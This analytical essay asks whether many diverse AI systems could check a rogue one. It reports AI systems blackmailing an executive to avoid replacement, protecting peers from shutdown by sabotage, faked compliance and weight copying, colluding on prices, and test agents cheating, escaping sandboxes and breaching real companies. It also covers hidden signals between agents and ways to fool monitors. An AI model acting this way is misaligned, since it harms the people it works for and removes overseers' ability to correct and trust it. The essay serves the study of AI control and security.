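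Architecture, the basic design of the network, probably matters less than it might seem. Kim and colleagues found that sharing an architecture raised agreement on wrong answers by about 8 percentage points on the larger leaderboard, and sharing a developer raised it by about 7. But models that shared neither still agreed on wrong answers far more often than chance would predict, and Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that switching to a very different architecture may not be enough to make models err in different ways.

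Feedback methods may matter more. After a model has learned from web text, developers use ratings from people or other models to train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes, and that this tendency was stronger in models trained to follow instructions. If such training commonly rewards answers that only look honest, many companies could produce systems with the same hidden fault, though nobody has measured how likely that is.

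Companies also depend on some of the same suppliers. Their agents may run on the same software, search the same sources and use the same security scanners. If an instruction hidden in a web page gets past this shared software, it could affect agents built on different models.

Finally, developers train models on other models' outputs, which can pass on traits that nobody intended to copy. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained only on the numbers sometimes began expressing a fondness for cats too, and filtering out mentions of cats would not have prevented this because the numbers contained none.

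More worrying traits can spread the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) made a teacher model cheat at chess by hacking the game, then trained students on its number sequences. The students tried to hack 58 percent of their games, compared with 11 percent for the original model. In another test, a student partly picked up a secret trigger, answering in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with a woman's name but never on prompts with a man's name.

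In these experiments, the teacher and student came from the same base model. Traits seem to pass much less easily between different ones. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer in either direction between a Qwen model and an OLMo model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find some, in small models. When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97 percent of students liked the teacher's favorite animal more than any comparison model did, and the typical increase was 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo models, 14 percent did, with a typical increase of 2.5 points. (The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a cheap training method that leaves most of the model unchanged, but Tang and colleagues also produced it without LoRA.)

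Hidden traits are therefore a more serious threat when thousands of systems descend from one open-weight model than when there are several separately trained models. This supports Amodei's concern about base models. But a company that trains its model on the outputs of a rival's model can still copy any faults visible in those outputs.

### Do shared mistakes mean shared goals?

Shared mistakes weaken a balance of power mainly by giving the defenders the same blind spots. The bank's and the cloud provider's systems could both be loyal and still miss the same trick by the runaway freight agent. But two models that give the same wrong answer about Colombian law may still have different goals. A majority of systems could turn against people without agreeing to cooperate, but they would have to share dispositions as well as errors.

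*Utility Engineering* (2025) tried to measure models' preferences by having them choose between possible outcomes. It found that larger models had more similar preferences, and suggested overlapping training data as the cause. But *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model ranked countries differently in different settings. A preference that depends on the setting is weaker evidence of a lasting goal, and choices on a questionnaire may not predict what a system would do with real power.

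Tests of behavior are more direct. Anthropic put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In the main version, each model had instructions to promote American interests. It then learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model with a system that had different goals. For some of the models, the table gives the share of trials in which the model tried to blackmail the executive.

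| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |
| Claude Opus 3 | Anthropic | 51% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | Anthropic | 10% |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | about 0% |

Fortune (2025) quotes Anthropic's researchers, who say the consistency across developers suggests the behavior is "not a quirk of any particular company's approach." That seems right, since five companies separately trained models that usually chose blackmail. But blackmail rates also varied widely between models, and the range among Anthropic's own models was almost as wide as the range in the whole table.

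Anthropic designed the scenario so that blackmail looked like the only way for the model to reach its goal, and it had seen no such behavior in real use. The test also put every model in the same situation. In an ordinary week, ten companies' email agents would face different situations, and few would have both a motive and an opportunity at the same time. But a single event could put many systems under the same pressure at once, for example if governments announced that every current system would be switched off on Friday. A shared disposition would be most dangerous in that case, and tests like Anthropic's are most relevant to it.

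Even then, people who had lost the defenders they were counting on would not necessarily face a united opponent. Each model in the test was protecting its own position or its assigned goal, so models that all resorted to blackmail could still make different demands.

Anthropic later traced the behavior to "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving," according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*. If so, web data caused misaligned behavior in this case, and other developers' models probably learned from similar stories. Anthropic has since fixed the fault, and no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in this test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) note in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training, so part of the problem may have been that nobody had checked earlier.

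*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes other faults in newer models, some of which sabotaged code or helped with fraud in tests. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) put 24 leading models through 904 scenarios that tested qualities such as honesty and willingness to accept correction. Most models had weaknesses in every category. Models that did well in one category tended to do well in the others, which is mildly encouraging because it suggests that some systems are more trustworthy overall and defenders could rely on those. But models may behave better when they recognize that they are being tested.

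### Making systems more different

Supporters of a balance of power can reply that companies give their models different characters, as the blackmail rates show, and that customers could choose to use a mixture. A bank might use one company's model to approve payments and another's to look for fraud. This is sensible, but models from different companies may still make the same mistakes.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested Google's Gemma and two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen as judges of factual claims. Gemma's errors resembled those of the larger Qwen model more than the two Qwen models' errors resembled each other. Replacing a judge's verdicts with those of a second group of models helped more when the two made less similar errors, with a gain of 10 points for the least similar pairing and 3 points for the most similar. This is suggestive at best, since there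 were only six setups. Retraining the same model from a new random starting point helps little. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, two judges made this way had more similar errors than two different models typically did.

Tieman and Markou offer a way to measure how much models differ without access to their inner workings. They compressed the models' answers to 100 open-ended requests in pairs, as in a zip file. If two answers together take up little more space than one, they share many patterns. They then subtracted the similarity that remained after they scrambled the order of the characters. The pairs of models that differed most on this measure had 48 percent less excess shared failure than the pairs that differed least. How similar the answers were in meaning made almost no difference to excess shared failure.

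The measure predicted less shared failure on all ten families of benchmarks, but fairly weakly, with a correlation of about −0.22 after allowing for accuracy and similarity in meaning. Tieman and Markou did not test whether a group of models chosen this way would work better. The failures they studied were wrong answers on exams, and models that compress differently could still share a tendency to deceive. To check for this, developers would have to compare models in tests of misbehavior across many situations.

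The way people combine the systems also affects how often the group fails. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models. A majority vote was right 84.3 percent of the time, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5 percent, but at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. An exam requires a single answer, and a majority vote rejects the correct one when only one model gives it. A security system can instead raise an alarm whenever any one of its monitors flags an action, but this produces more false alarms. If each of fifteen monitors wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless actions, independently of the others, the group will flag 14 percent of them.

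Defenders can also add checks that don't depend on a language model's judgment. Ghanem recommends formal verification and conventional tools that search code for known kinds of flaws, because they don't inherit a model's blind spots. These checks work only for faults that someone can define precisely, so they could catch the freight agent exploiting a known software bug but couldn't catch it misleading a supplier.

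Diversity also has drawbacks. If the most accurate models are the most alike, a defender who wants an independent opinion may have to use a less accurate model. Companies will also be tempted to copy whatever training method currently works best, which is good for each of them until the method turns out to have a flaw. Finally, diversity makes it far less likely that the majority of systems will fail, but more likely that the majority will have to deal with at least one misaligned system. In the example with ten systems, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 65 percent if they are independent, but only 45 percent if half the risk is shared.

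## Would AI systems side with each other against people?

A varied population of AI systems will probably include some misaligned ones, and these could work together even if they went wrong for unrelated reasons. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave this answer to the balance-of-power argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on the blog Cold Takes. He calls the argument a reasonable objection to many horror stories about new military technology, but writes that if AI systems collectively want something different from people and are willing to coordinate, what matters is "the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans."

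Barak's method would count such systems as defenders even though they would side with the attackers. Suppose defenders appear to hold 50 percent of the world's compute and attackers 1 percent. If systems running on half of the defenders' compute join the attackers, the attackers hold 26 percent and the defenders 25, even before accounting for any advantage attack has over defense.

Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. He expects some warning signs of a revolt, such as scattered incidents, but doubts that people could stop it in time, because rebels mostly behave until they see a chance to win together, and then quickly start fighting. However, he assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems would coordinate, and leaves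 open how likely that is.

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that sufficiently intelligent systems would collude, because they could study one another's code to work out who would keep an agreement. People can't do that reliably, so they could not join these agreements. He expects that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another and leave humanity out.

In one of his examples, one AI system designs nanotechnology and another checks the design for danger. The designer secretly wants staples, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves the design. If the checker can verify this commitment, it approves the design, even though the designer never learned what the checker wanted.

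### What collusion needs

AI systems will collude only if they have something to gain together, a way to communicate, reason to trust one another, and no better offer from people.

AI systems with different goals can still gain by working together against people. The staple and paperclip systems both get nothing if people switch them off. If they defeat people and then toss a coin for control of the world, each has a 50 percent chance of getting everything. But they could also gain by siding with people. A system might prefer a deal with people if it expected to lose to its rival afterward, or if its goals were partly the same as ours. AI systems would leave people out only if people were worse partners than other AI systems, which is why Yudkowsky's point about verifying agreements matters.

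AI systems could probably communicate with each other easily. Agents that work together exchange a lot of text, and they could hide signals in messages that look ordinary to a human reader. Developers can have another system reword the messages in transit to remove hidden signals, but this may also remove useful detail. Systems can also coordinate in some ways without messages, by watching or predicting each other's actions.

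Trust between present AI systems looks much harder. Researchers cannot reliably read a large model's goals from its inner workings, and there is little reason to think another model can. A system that proposes a plot might be talking to a system loyal to people, or to a developer running a test. If AI systems learn to read one another's goals, a single loyal one could tell people what it found. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strongest if none of the systems with this ability is loyal.

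AI systems may also be bad at cooperating with anyone. Developers usually train agents to treat the rest of the world as a fixed source of feedback. *Solipsistic superintelligence is unlikely to be cooperative* (2026), from Google DeepMind, argues that a superintelligence trained this way is unlikely to cooperate. That would be bad for the people living with it, but it could also make a conspiracy among AI systems harder to sustain.

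Finally, people can offer conspirators something in return for confessing. Competition authorities do this with cartels, often by waiving penalties for the first member that confesses. How well it would work on AI systems depends on how much they want. Suppose 20 systems plan to divide the world equally and have a 50 percent chance of success. Each can expect 2.5 percent of the world on average, and nobody would offer that much for a confession, so a system that wanted as many resources as possible would turn down any realistic offer. One that mainly wanted to keep running might confess in return for a guarantee that it could, perhaps with legal protection, if it believed people would keep their word.

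### Can fifty systems keep a secret?

Suppose a plot needs the silence of 50 AI systems, and each keeps the secret with probability 0.95. If they decide independently, the secret survives with probability

0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08.

If all 50 are copies that decide alike, either all of them keep the secret or none does, so the probability is 0.95.

The number of separate decisions matters more than the number of systems. If the 50 systems are ten copies each of five models, and copies of the same model always decide alike, the probability that they all keep the secret is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. A world with millions of AI systems but only a handful of base models could therefore be much closer to the dangerous case than the first calculation suggests. The result also depends on how reliably each system keeps the secret. If 50 independent systems each keep it with probability 0.99, the probability that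 they all do is about 0.61.

All this assumes that one leak is enough, but a leak only helps if people believe it. False accusations would add up across many systems, as false alarms do across many monitors. People might start to ignore the reports, and the accused systems would have a strong reason to encourage this. An informant is most useful if it can point to evidence that people can check for themselves.

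### Drexler's reply

Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in 2022 that people could safely get answers from a group of superintelligent systems without trusting any of them individually, as long as people designed the group to make collusion too difficult.

In such a group, several different systems propose answers, and others look for faults in them. A single critic that refuses to collude can expose a deception. Each system receives only the information its task requires, and messages travel through a few controlled channels. The developers use a fixed model that keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot repay another system for earlier help. The systems would also struggle to time a joint action without a shared clock. Auditors can rerun a saved copy many times with different inputs, which makes lying risky for a system that can't tell which run is real.

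This design weakens most of the conditions for collusion by limiting communication and giving the systems almost no basis for trust. Rewards can also give each system a reason to report faults. Suppose two critics divide a fixed reward in proportion to the faults each reports, or equally if neither reports any. If they agree to stay silent, either could still take the whole reward by reporting a single fault. This works only if the critics care more about the reward than about whatever they would gain by colluding.

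Drexler was answering the claim that superintelligent systems would inevitably collude, so one workable design is enough to refute it, even if other designs would fail. Yudkowsky replied that if 20 minds much smarter than ours could all do better by cooperating, it would be hubris to think we could keep them from cooperating. He accepted that weaker systems might fail to cooperate, but asked how people could use them to stop stronger systems from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that the weaker systems could design and test defenses, which people would build before the stronger systems arrived.

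Karnofsky was more hopeful about such arrangements than his earlier essay might suggest. His Cold Takes post *High-level hopes for AI alignment* considers training some AI systems only to find and repair security flaws. A general-purpose system with aims of its own might not report a flaw that could be useful to it later. A specialist would earn its reward by reporting the flaw, and would gain little by hiding it if other specialists were also searching. Karnofsky would also include weaker systems with different limitations, so that a powerful system would have to deceive a variety of others.

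He saw two ways this could fail. Auditors with unintended aims might still serve those aims best by hiding the most important problems from people. Even if an honest auditor spoke up, its dispute with the accused system could become too complicated for a person to judge, much as an eight-year-old might struggle to tell which of two arguing adults was lying.

Drexler's case is persuasive for a group of question-answering systems that one organization designs and controls. A worldwide balance of power would lack much of this protection. The systems at the bank and the cloud provider that are supposed to catch the runaway freight agent may keep records for months, use the internet, and deal with each other every day. Nobody decides what all of them may know or whom they may contact. The world's many AI systems would have different owners, which should make a universal conspiracy difficult, but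 a plot might need only the few systems in a position to notice it. Companies and governments could still apply Drexler's methods to those few.

### AI sellers that keep prices high

The best-known experiments on AI systems cooperating without instructions are about pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms. In each of 300 periods, each agent set a price and was then shown the other's price and its own sales and profit. The agents could keep notes but not message each other, and neither was told that its competitor was a machine. They were instructed to maximize long-run profit, and nothing in the instructions suggested colluding or punishing a rival.

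If the product costs 1 to make, the competitive price in this market is about 1.47. At that price, neither firm can gain by changing only its own price. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.93. The demand formula gives the following profits per period.

| Prices | Profit of firm A | Profit of firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.93 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
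| A cuts to 1.66, B stays at 1.93 | 41.2 | 20.0 |

A gains 7.5 for one period by undercutting. If B responds by charging the competitive price and A follows, A earns 11.4 less in each later period than it would have by staying at the high price. A firm that expects even one such period of retaliation should therefore keep its price high.

The agents behaved much as this reasoning would predict. Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts and averaged the results over the last 50 periods. Prices were above the competitive level with both prompts. The first prompt included an instruction not to undermine profitability, and total profits came close to a monopolist's. The second mentioned that lower prices usually sell more, and prices were lower than with the first. Agents given the first prompt also answered correctly when asked about the effect of lower prices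 on sales, so the wording seems to have changed what they took into account rather than what information they had.

To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices than it had originally. The main result also held with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. In a related experiment in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that could sell several products divided the market between them.

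The effect is weaker in some models. Garra (2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*. Average prices were above the competitive level in 76 percent of runs with the first prompt, but only 29 percent with the second. Adding a warning to the prompt lowered prices somewhat. Charging the agents expected damages for high prices brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a third seller that behaved randomly had the strongest effect. This supports Drexler's view that circumstances matter, since the original market had only two sellers, who met repeatedly and could see each other's every move.

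Economists call this collusion, but it served the agents' owners, who made money at their customers' expense. The experiments show that AI systems can find a cooperative arrangement without communicating, and keep to it because breaking it would bring retaliation. They provide much less evidence about whether the systems would use this ability against their owners.

### Would one model protect another?

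Experiments on shutdown address that question more directly, because defender AI would often have to report or switch off other systems. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) tested eight leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers told each model about its past dealings with another AI system, then gave it a task that put the other system at risk. In one scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain ordered Gemini 3 Pro to decommission a server, which would have shut down the other system (Toback, *I’m Sorry Hal, I Can’t Say That*, 2026).

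All eight models sometimes protected their peer, though nobody had asked them to. They made deliberate errors, changed settings to prevent a shutdown, pretended to comply when they expected monitoring, and tried to copy the peer's weights to another server. They did this more often for peers that had been cooperative, at rates of up to 99 percent, but they also did it for peers they recognized as uncooperative. Models were also more likely to protect themselves when a peer was present.

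*From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (2026) lists another method, in which a model scores a peer higher than it deserves. This would be a serious fault in an auditor.

The 99 percent figure is the highest rate, not an average, and the researchers had introduced the two systems to each other. A bank's fraud monitor would normally have no information about the freight agent's past. Reluctance to shut down a peer could also come from a general caution about destroying things, or from stories about AI in the training data. But the tests also show that a monitor might protect a rogue system even if the two haven't coordinated. The tests involved no promise of anything in return, so the protection didn't depend on communication or trust between the two systems.

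### Barak on present models

Barak is more reassuring. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), he wrote that current models show "bounded misalignment." When a model fails at a task, it usually still does something related. It might follow an instruction literally and miss the point, or break an obvious rule in order to finish. It generally doesn't pretend to do the task while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal.

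If Barak is right, a model doing a task and a model monitoring it may both make mistakes, but not in pursuit of a shared agenda, so adding monitors helps. If each monitor catches a harmful action 30 percent of the time, independently of the others, at least one of ten will catch it about 97 percent of the time. Shared blind spots would lower that figure, and collusion among all ten would reduce it to zero. People could also use their strongest models as monitors, instead of relying on weaker ones that seemed less likely to scheme.

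Barak's evidence is that models can already make long plans and still don't seem to scheme. He mentions an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old geometry conjecture with reasoning that filled 125 pages even in summary. The peer-preservation experiments fit his description less well, since those models pursued a goal nobody had given them, and some pretended to comply. But protecting one peer in a test is very different from pursuing a lasting agenda shared by many systems.

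Barak admits that scheming could emerge as models become more capable, and says he has neither defined bounded misalignment precisely nor shown that it is the main kind of misalignment in current models. Some people think that models already collude and are too good at it to get caught. Barak proposes monitoring models throughout training so that developers can catch scheming early, which works only if models start scheming before they become good at hiding it. The unreleased models that Mills described in November, which sometimes hid their reasoning or invented cover stories, could be an early case of this. Researchers noticed that behavior, but they can't count the times they missed it.

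## Does AI help attackers or defenders more in computer security?

Loyal AI systems can't contain a rogue AI that breaks into computers faster than they can secure them. Attackers and defenders can use the same skill, since anyone who finds a flaw in a program can repair it or exploit it. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask which side gains when both invest more. Better AI has much the same effect as more investment. If flaws become ten times cheaper to find, each side can find as many as it once could with ten times the budget.

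They argue that extra investment often favors attack at first and defense later. They compare this to building a wall along a border. Half a wall achieves little because an attacker can go around it. Finishing the wall therefore much more than doubles its value. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and Germany's invasion in 1940 depended on that gap.

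### Finding more flaws

A zero-day is a flaw that an attacker knows about but the software's developers and users don't. Imagine a program with 100 flaws. Attackers and defenders each find a share x of them, independently, and the defenders repair every flaw they find. The attackers find 100x flaws, and the defenders have missed a share 1 − x of those, so the number of zero-days is

100 × x × (1 − x).

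If a program has 100 flaws and attackers and defenders search for them independently, attackers will on average find 9 that defenders miss if each side finds a tenth of the flaws, 25 if each finds half, 9 again if each finds nine-tenths, and about 1 if each finds 99 percent. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both gives attackers more to use. Later, defenders have found nearly all the flaws, so few are left for attackers.

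Defenders with more resources reach the safe end sooner. If they find 90 flaws while the attackers find 10, the attackers can expect just one zero-day. This supports Barak's argument, which relies on defenders having far more compute.

Some conflicts do not end up favoring defense. When a ship fires interceptors at incoming missiles, each interceptor may miss, so if both sides fire twice as many, about twice as many missiles get through. Software is different because it has a limited number of flaws, and each repair removes one permanently.

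Garfinkel and Dafoe add that defenders gain if both sides tend to find the same flaws, as they might with similar AI tools. In the example where each side finds half the flaws, the attackers have 25 zero-days. If the defenders' half included 80 percent of what the attackers found, the attackers would have only 10. So the similarity between AI models, which gives monitors shared blind spots, could help defenders here. It would not help against a rogue with a better or very different model, which could find flaws that all the defenders' tools miss.

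The calculation also assumes that programmers add no new flaws. Suppose they add 10 a month, and defenders find half of all existing flaws each month. The total then settles at 20 (10 ÷ 0.5). If AI doubles the amount of new code, and with it the number of new flaws, defenders must find every flaw every month to keep the total at 20. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore expect a decisive advantage for defense only if defenders can find a large majority of flaws, and find them faster than new ones appear.

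### Fixes that nobody installs

A developer's repair protects only the people who install it. Defenders do much worse in the example if owners install only 60 percent of the fixes. When each side finds 99 percent of the flaws, the attackers know about 99, and the defenders have found 98 of those. Owners have fixed about 59 of the 98, which leaves 40 open to attack. More searching by both sides barely helps, since 35 flaws would be left open if each side found half of them and 41 if each found 90 percent.

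Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, so defenders may gain very little from finding more flaws than attackers do if many owners don't install the fixes. Suppose defenders find 90 flaws and attackers find 10. If owners skip 40 percent of the 90 fixes, 36 known flaws stay open, and attackers who study the fixes can use all 36 as well as the one zero-day that only they found.

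AI makes it easier to turn a published fix into an attack. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google and its security firm Mandiant caught an AI framework exploiting already patched flaws without human input. The number of fixes is also growing. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), has told organizations to prepare for a "patch wave" as AI uncovers old flaws in quick succession.

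### What defenders gained in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, helped find 271 flaws in the Firefox browser alone, according to RUSI's *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*. An earlier Claude model had found 22, 14 of them high-severity. Attackers have paid from a few hundred thousand to several million dollars for an exploit for a single browser zero-day, and zero-day exploits have historically stayed useful for an average of 6.9 years. Removing 271 flaws could therefore cost attackers a great deal, though nobody has disclosed how serious those flaws were. Anthropic also gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing so they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

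Other developers are also fixing flaws at an unusual rate. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying that major technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers use, patched more than a thousand flaws in October.

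Defenders gain most when they find a flaw before anyone depends on the software. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures that quantum computers could not forge. Mythos Preview and one researcher found the attack in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000, after two years of expert review had missed it. It effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, so a key that should take 2¹²⁸ steps to break would take 2⁶⁴, about 18 quintillion times fewer. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, and because no one had deployed it, no one had to update anything. An attacker who found the same weakness ten years later might have kept it secret.

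Formal verification can do even more, because it rules out whole classes of flaws instead of removing them one at a time. In October, Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs it found. Experts had needed 20 person-years to verify seL4, the core of one small operating system. In the example, a proof lowers the number of flaws that exist, so an attacker with a better model gains nothing by searching for the kinds it has ruled out.

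But a proof guarantees only the specific property that was proved. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. It would not stop an intruder who guessed a weak password.

### Attacks run by AI

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that it had disrupted an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002. According to Palo Alto Networks' *The Dawn of the Autonomous Agent*, AI agents in this campaign looked for ways in, exploited flaws and analyzed what they found. Anthropic had noticed the activity in mid-September and had taken about ten days to work out its extent. The group had targeted roughly 30 organizations and broken into a few.

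Attackers have since used AI in other ways. In May 2026, Google reported the first case it had seen of a hacking group using a zero-day exploit that AI had written (Curry, *Google Reports First AI-Built Zero-Day Exploit as Cyber Model Fears Grow*, 2026). In September, Google reported that a group of AI agents had compromised thousands of login credentials in under six hours (SiliconANGLE, *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, 2026).

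Even so, attacks at first seemed to lag behind repairs. On September 22, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Officials still had not seen one on November 3. Three weeks later, the NCSC said there had been "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency may have recognized the trend late because organizations often take time to discover or report intrusions. It gave no figures, so we can't tell how large the rise was.

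One reason for the change is that attack tools have become easy to get. ARTEX, an AI framework for testing network security, also turned up in intrusions that security companies linked to state-aligned groups. Its developer withdrew the public code on October 8. The Hacker News (2026) reports in *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* that researchers counted 8,427 ARTEX control consoles visible on the internet between June 1 and November 24, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. The weekly number of new consoles rose from fewer than 10 in August to between 900 and 1,300. This is not a count of attackers, because many consoles belong to researchers and security testers, and a console that moves to a new address is counted twice. But the increase suggests that defenders can't rely on withdrawing a tool once people have copies.

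Switzerland confirmed its first five attacks by AI agents in late November. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that four succeeded, including two against operators of critical infrastructure, but that none caused major disruption. The true success rate may be lower than four in five, because the victims came forward voluntarily and an organization that easily blocked an attack might not have reported it. Italian authorities described campaigns in which agents broke into many systems within a few hours.

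People who respond to cyberattacks are in short supply. In *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge*, Hogg (2026) describes a November weekend when companies that had suffered AI-enabled attacks kept phoning Greg Davison. He asked incident-response firms to help, but they had no room for more work.

The NCSC found that AI had made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, often with the help of cheap open models, but it stressed that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel." The 60 percent example would lead us to expect this, because attackers don't need to be ahead of defenders in finding flaws if owners leave so many known ones open. Ordinary security work, such as installing updates and protecting passwords, could therefore have stopped many of these attacks.

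### When models under test reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into real systems while their developers were testing their hacking skills. The models were supposed to attack only practice targets, and the developers had switched off some of the usual safeguards for the tests.

| Affected systems | Start of activity | Who noticed, and when | Known harm |
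|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's research network | Unauthorized internet access by May 26 | A team saw some activity in late May; an alert on July 19 led to a full investigation | An outage and intruders with administrator access, but no effect on customer data |
| Hugging Face | About July 10 | Hugging Face, in the week of July 13 | Intruders took credentials and a limited amount of private data |
| Three organizations that Anthropic's models reached | As early as April | Anthropic, on July 23 and 24 | Stolen credentials, access to several hundred database rows, and harmful code on 15 systems |

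According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an unreleased research model was mainly responsible for the incident. Its agents were trying to cheat on a test of hacking skills and searched for the answers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They persisted partly because some of the problems may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 problems, and those accounted for 93 percent of the problems the agents discussed with each other.

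The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found ways to exchange messages and began dividing up the work. One told the others to wait while it prepared the next step, and they did. Another recognized that it should not attack a real company and paused, until a fellow agent gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. So the models colluded, at least in the sense that they worked together against their developer's restrictions. But they were mostly copies of one model with a narrow common aim, and they often got in each other's way.

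Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI that sorts security alerts. It then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agents ran on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and helped reconstruct an attack by one of the most capable models in existence. This is some evidence that slightly weaker systems can catch a stronger one.

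However, they did not catch it before it had done damage. The agents had spread through several of Hugging Face's internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models, but the agents were looking for test answers. An intruder that wanted to destroy data or plant hidden code could have done so in the same weekend.

Hugging Face published its account on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI realized on July 20 that the agents were its own, 55 days after they had first reached the internet without permission. Some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs in May, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July had not heard about them. OpenAI repaired the affected service and restarted the tests, and the agents soon got out again. OpenAI (2026) also found that the agents had used four accounts on other services during the incident.

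OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which three models broke into the systems of three organizations. The developers had told the models they had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left them connected. One older model kept attacking after it recognized that a system was real, while the newest stopped on its own when it realized this.

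Anthropic reached two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed anything. In one incident, a model published harmful code in a public software registry, and the registry's automatic security checks removed it after about an hour. By then the code had run on 15 systems, including one at a security company.

These models mostly used basic methods, so better defenses could have stopped them. Google also said in September that its Gemini model had breached three companies during a security test. Some organizations' failure to notice an intruder is more worrying for a balance of power than the intruders' skill, because a rogue AI trying to stay hidden would presumably look for victims like these.

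### Barak's long-run case for defense

Barak expects computer security to favor defenders in the end. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he argues that software is insecure partly because developers earn money from new features, while a flaw costs them nothing until someone exploits it. If AI makes programming almost free, developers no longer have to choose between adding features and fixing flaws. He points to TeX, a typesetting program with almost no bugs. Its creator, the computer scientist Donald Knuth, stopped adding features in 1990 and has only fixed bugs since.

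Most companies will keep adding features, though, and cheap programming will let them add more. Customers often bear the losses when someone exploits a flaw, so developers may still do too little to prevent attacks. Cheap programming will make software safer only if developers spend enough of what they save on checking and repairing their code.

The virtual security staff that Barak imagines for hospitals and small firms could make a bigger difference by getting more fixes installed. When each side finds 99 percent of the flaws, raising the share of fixes installed from 60 to 95 percent cuts the number of open flaws from about 40 in every 100 to about 6. Britain is developing an AI defense system called Cyber Shield, but an official at its National Cyber Security Centre argues that defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can.

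Barak accepts that attackers may benefit first because they may adopt AI earlier. The RUSI commentary likewise argues that the danger is greatest before defenders adapt. When easy-to-use hacking tools spread in the 2000s, attackers adopted them, but defenders then made them a standard part of their own testing. This is a reasonable precedent, although those tools could not run a whole attack by themselves.

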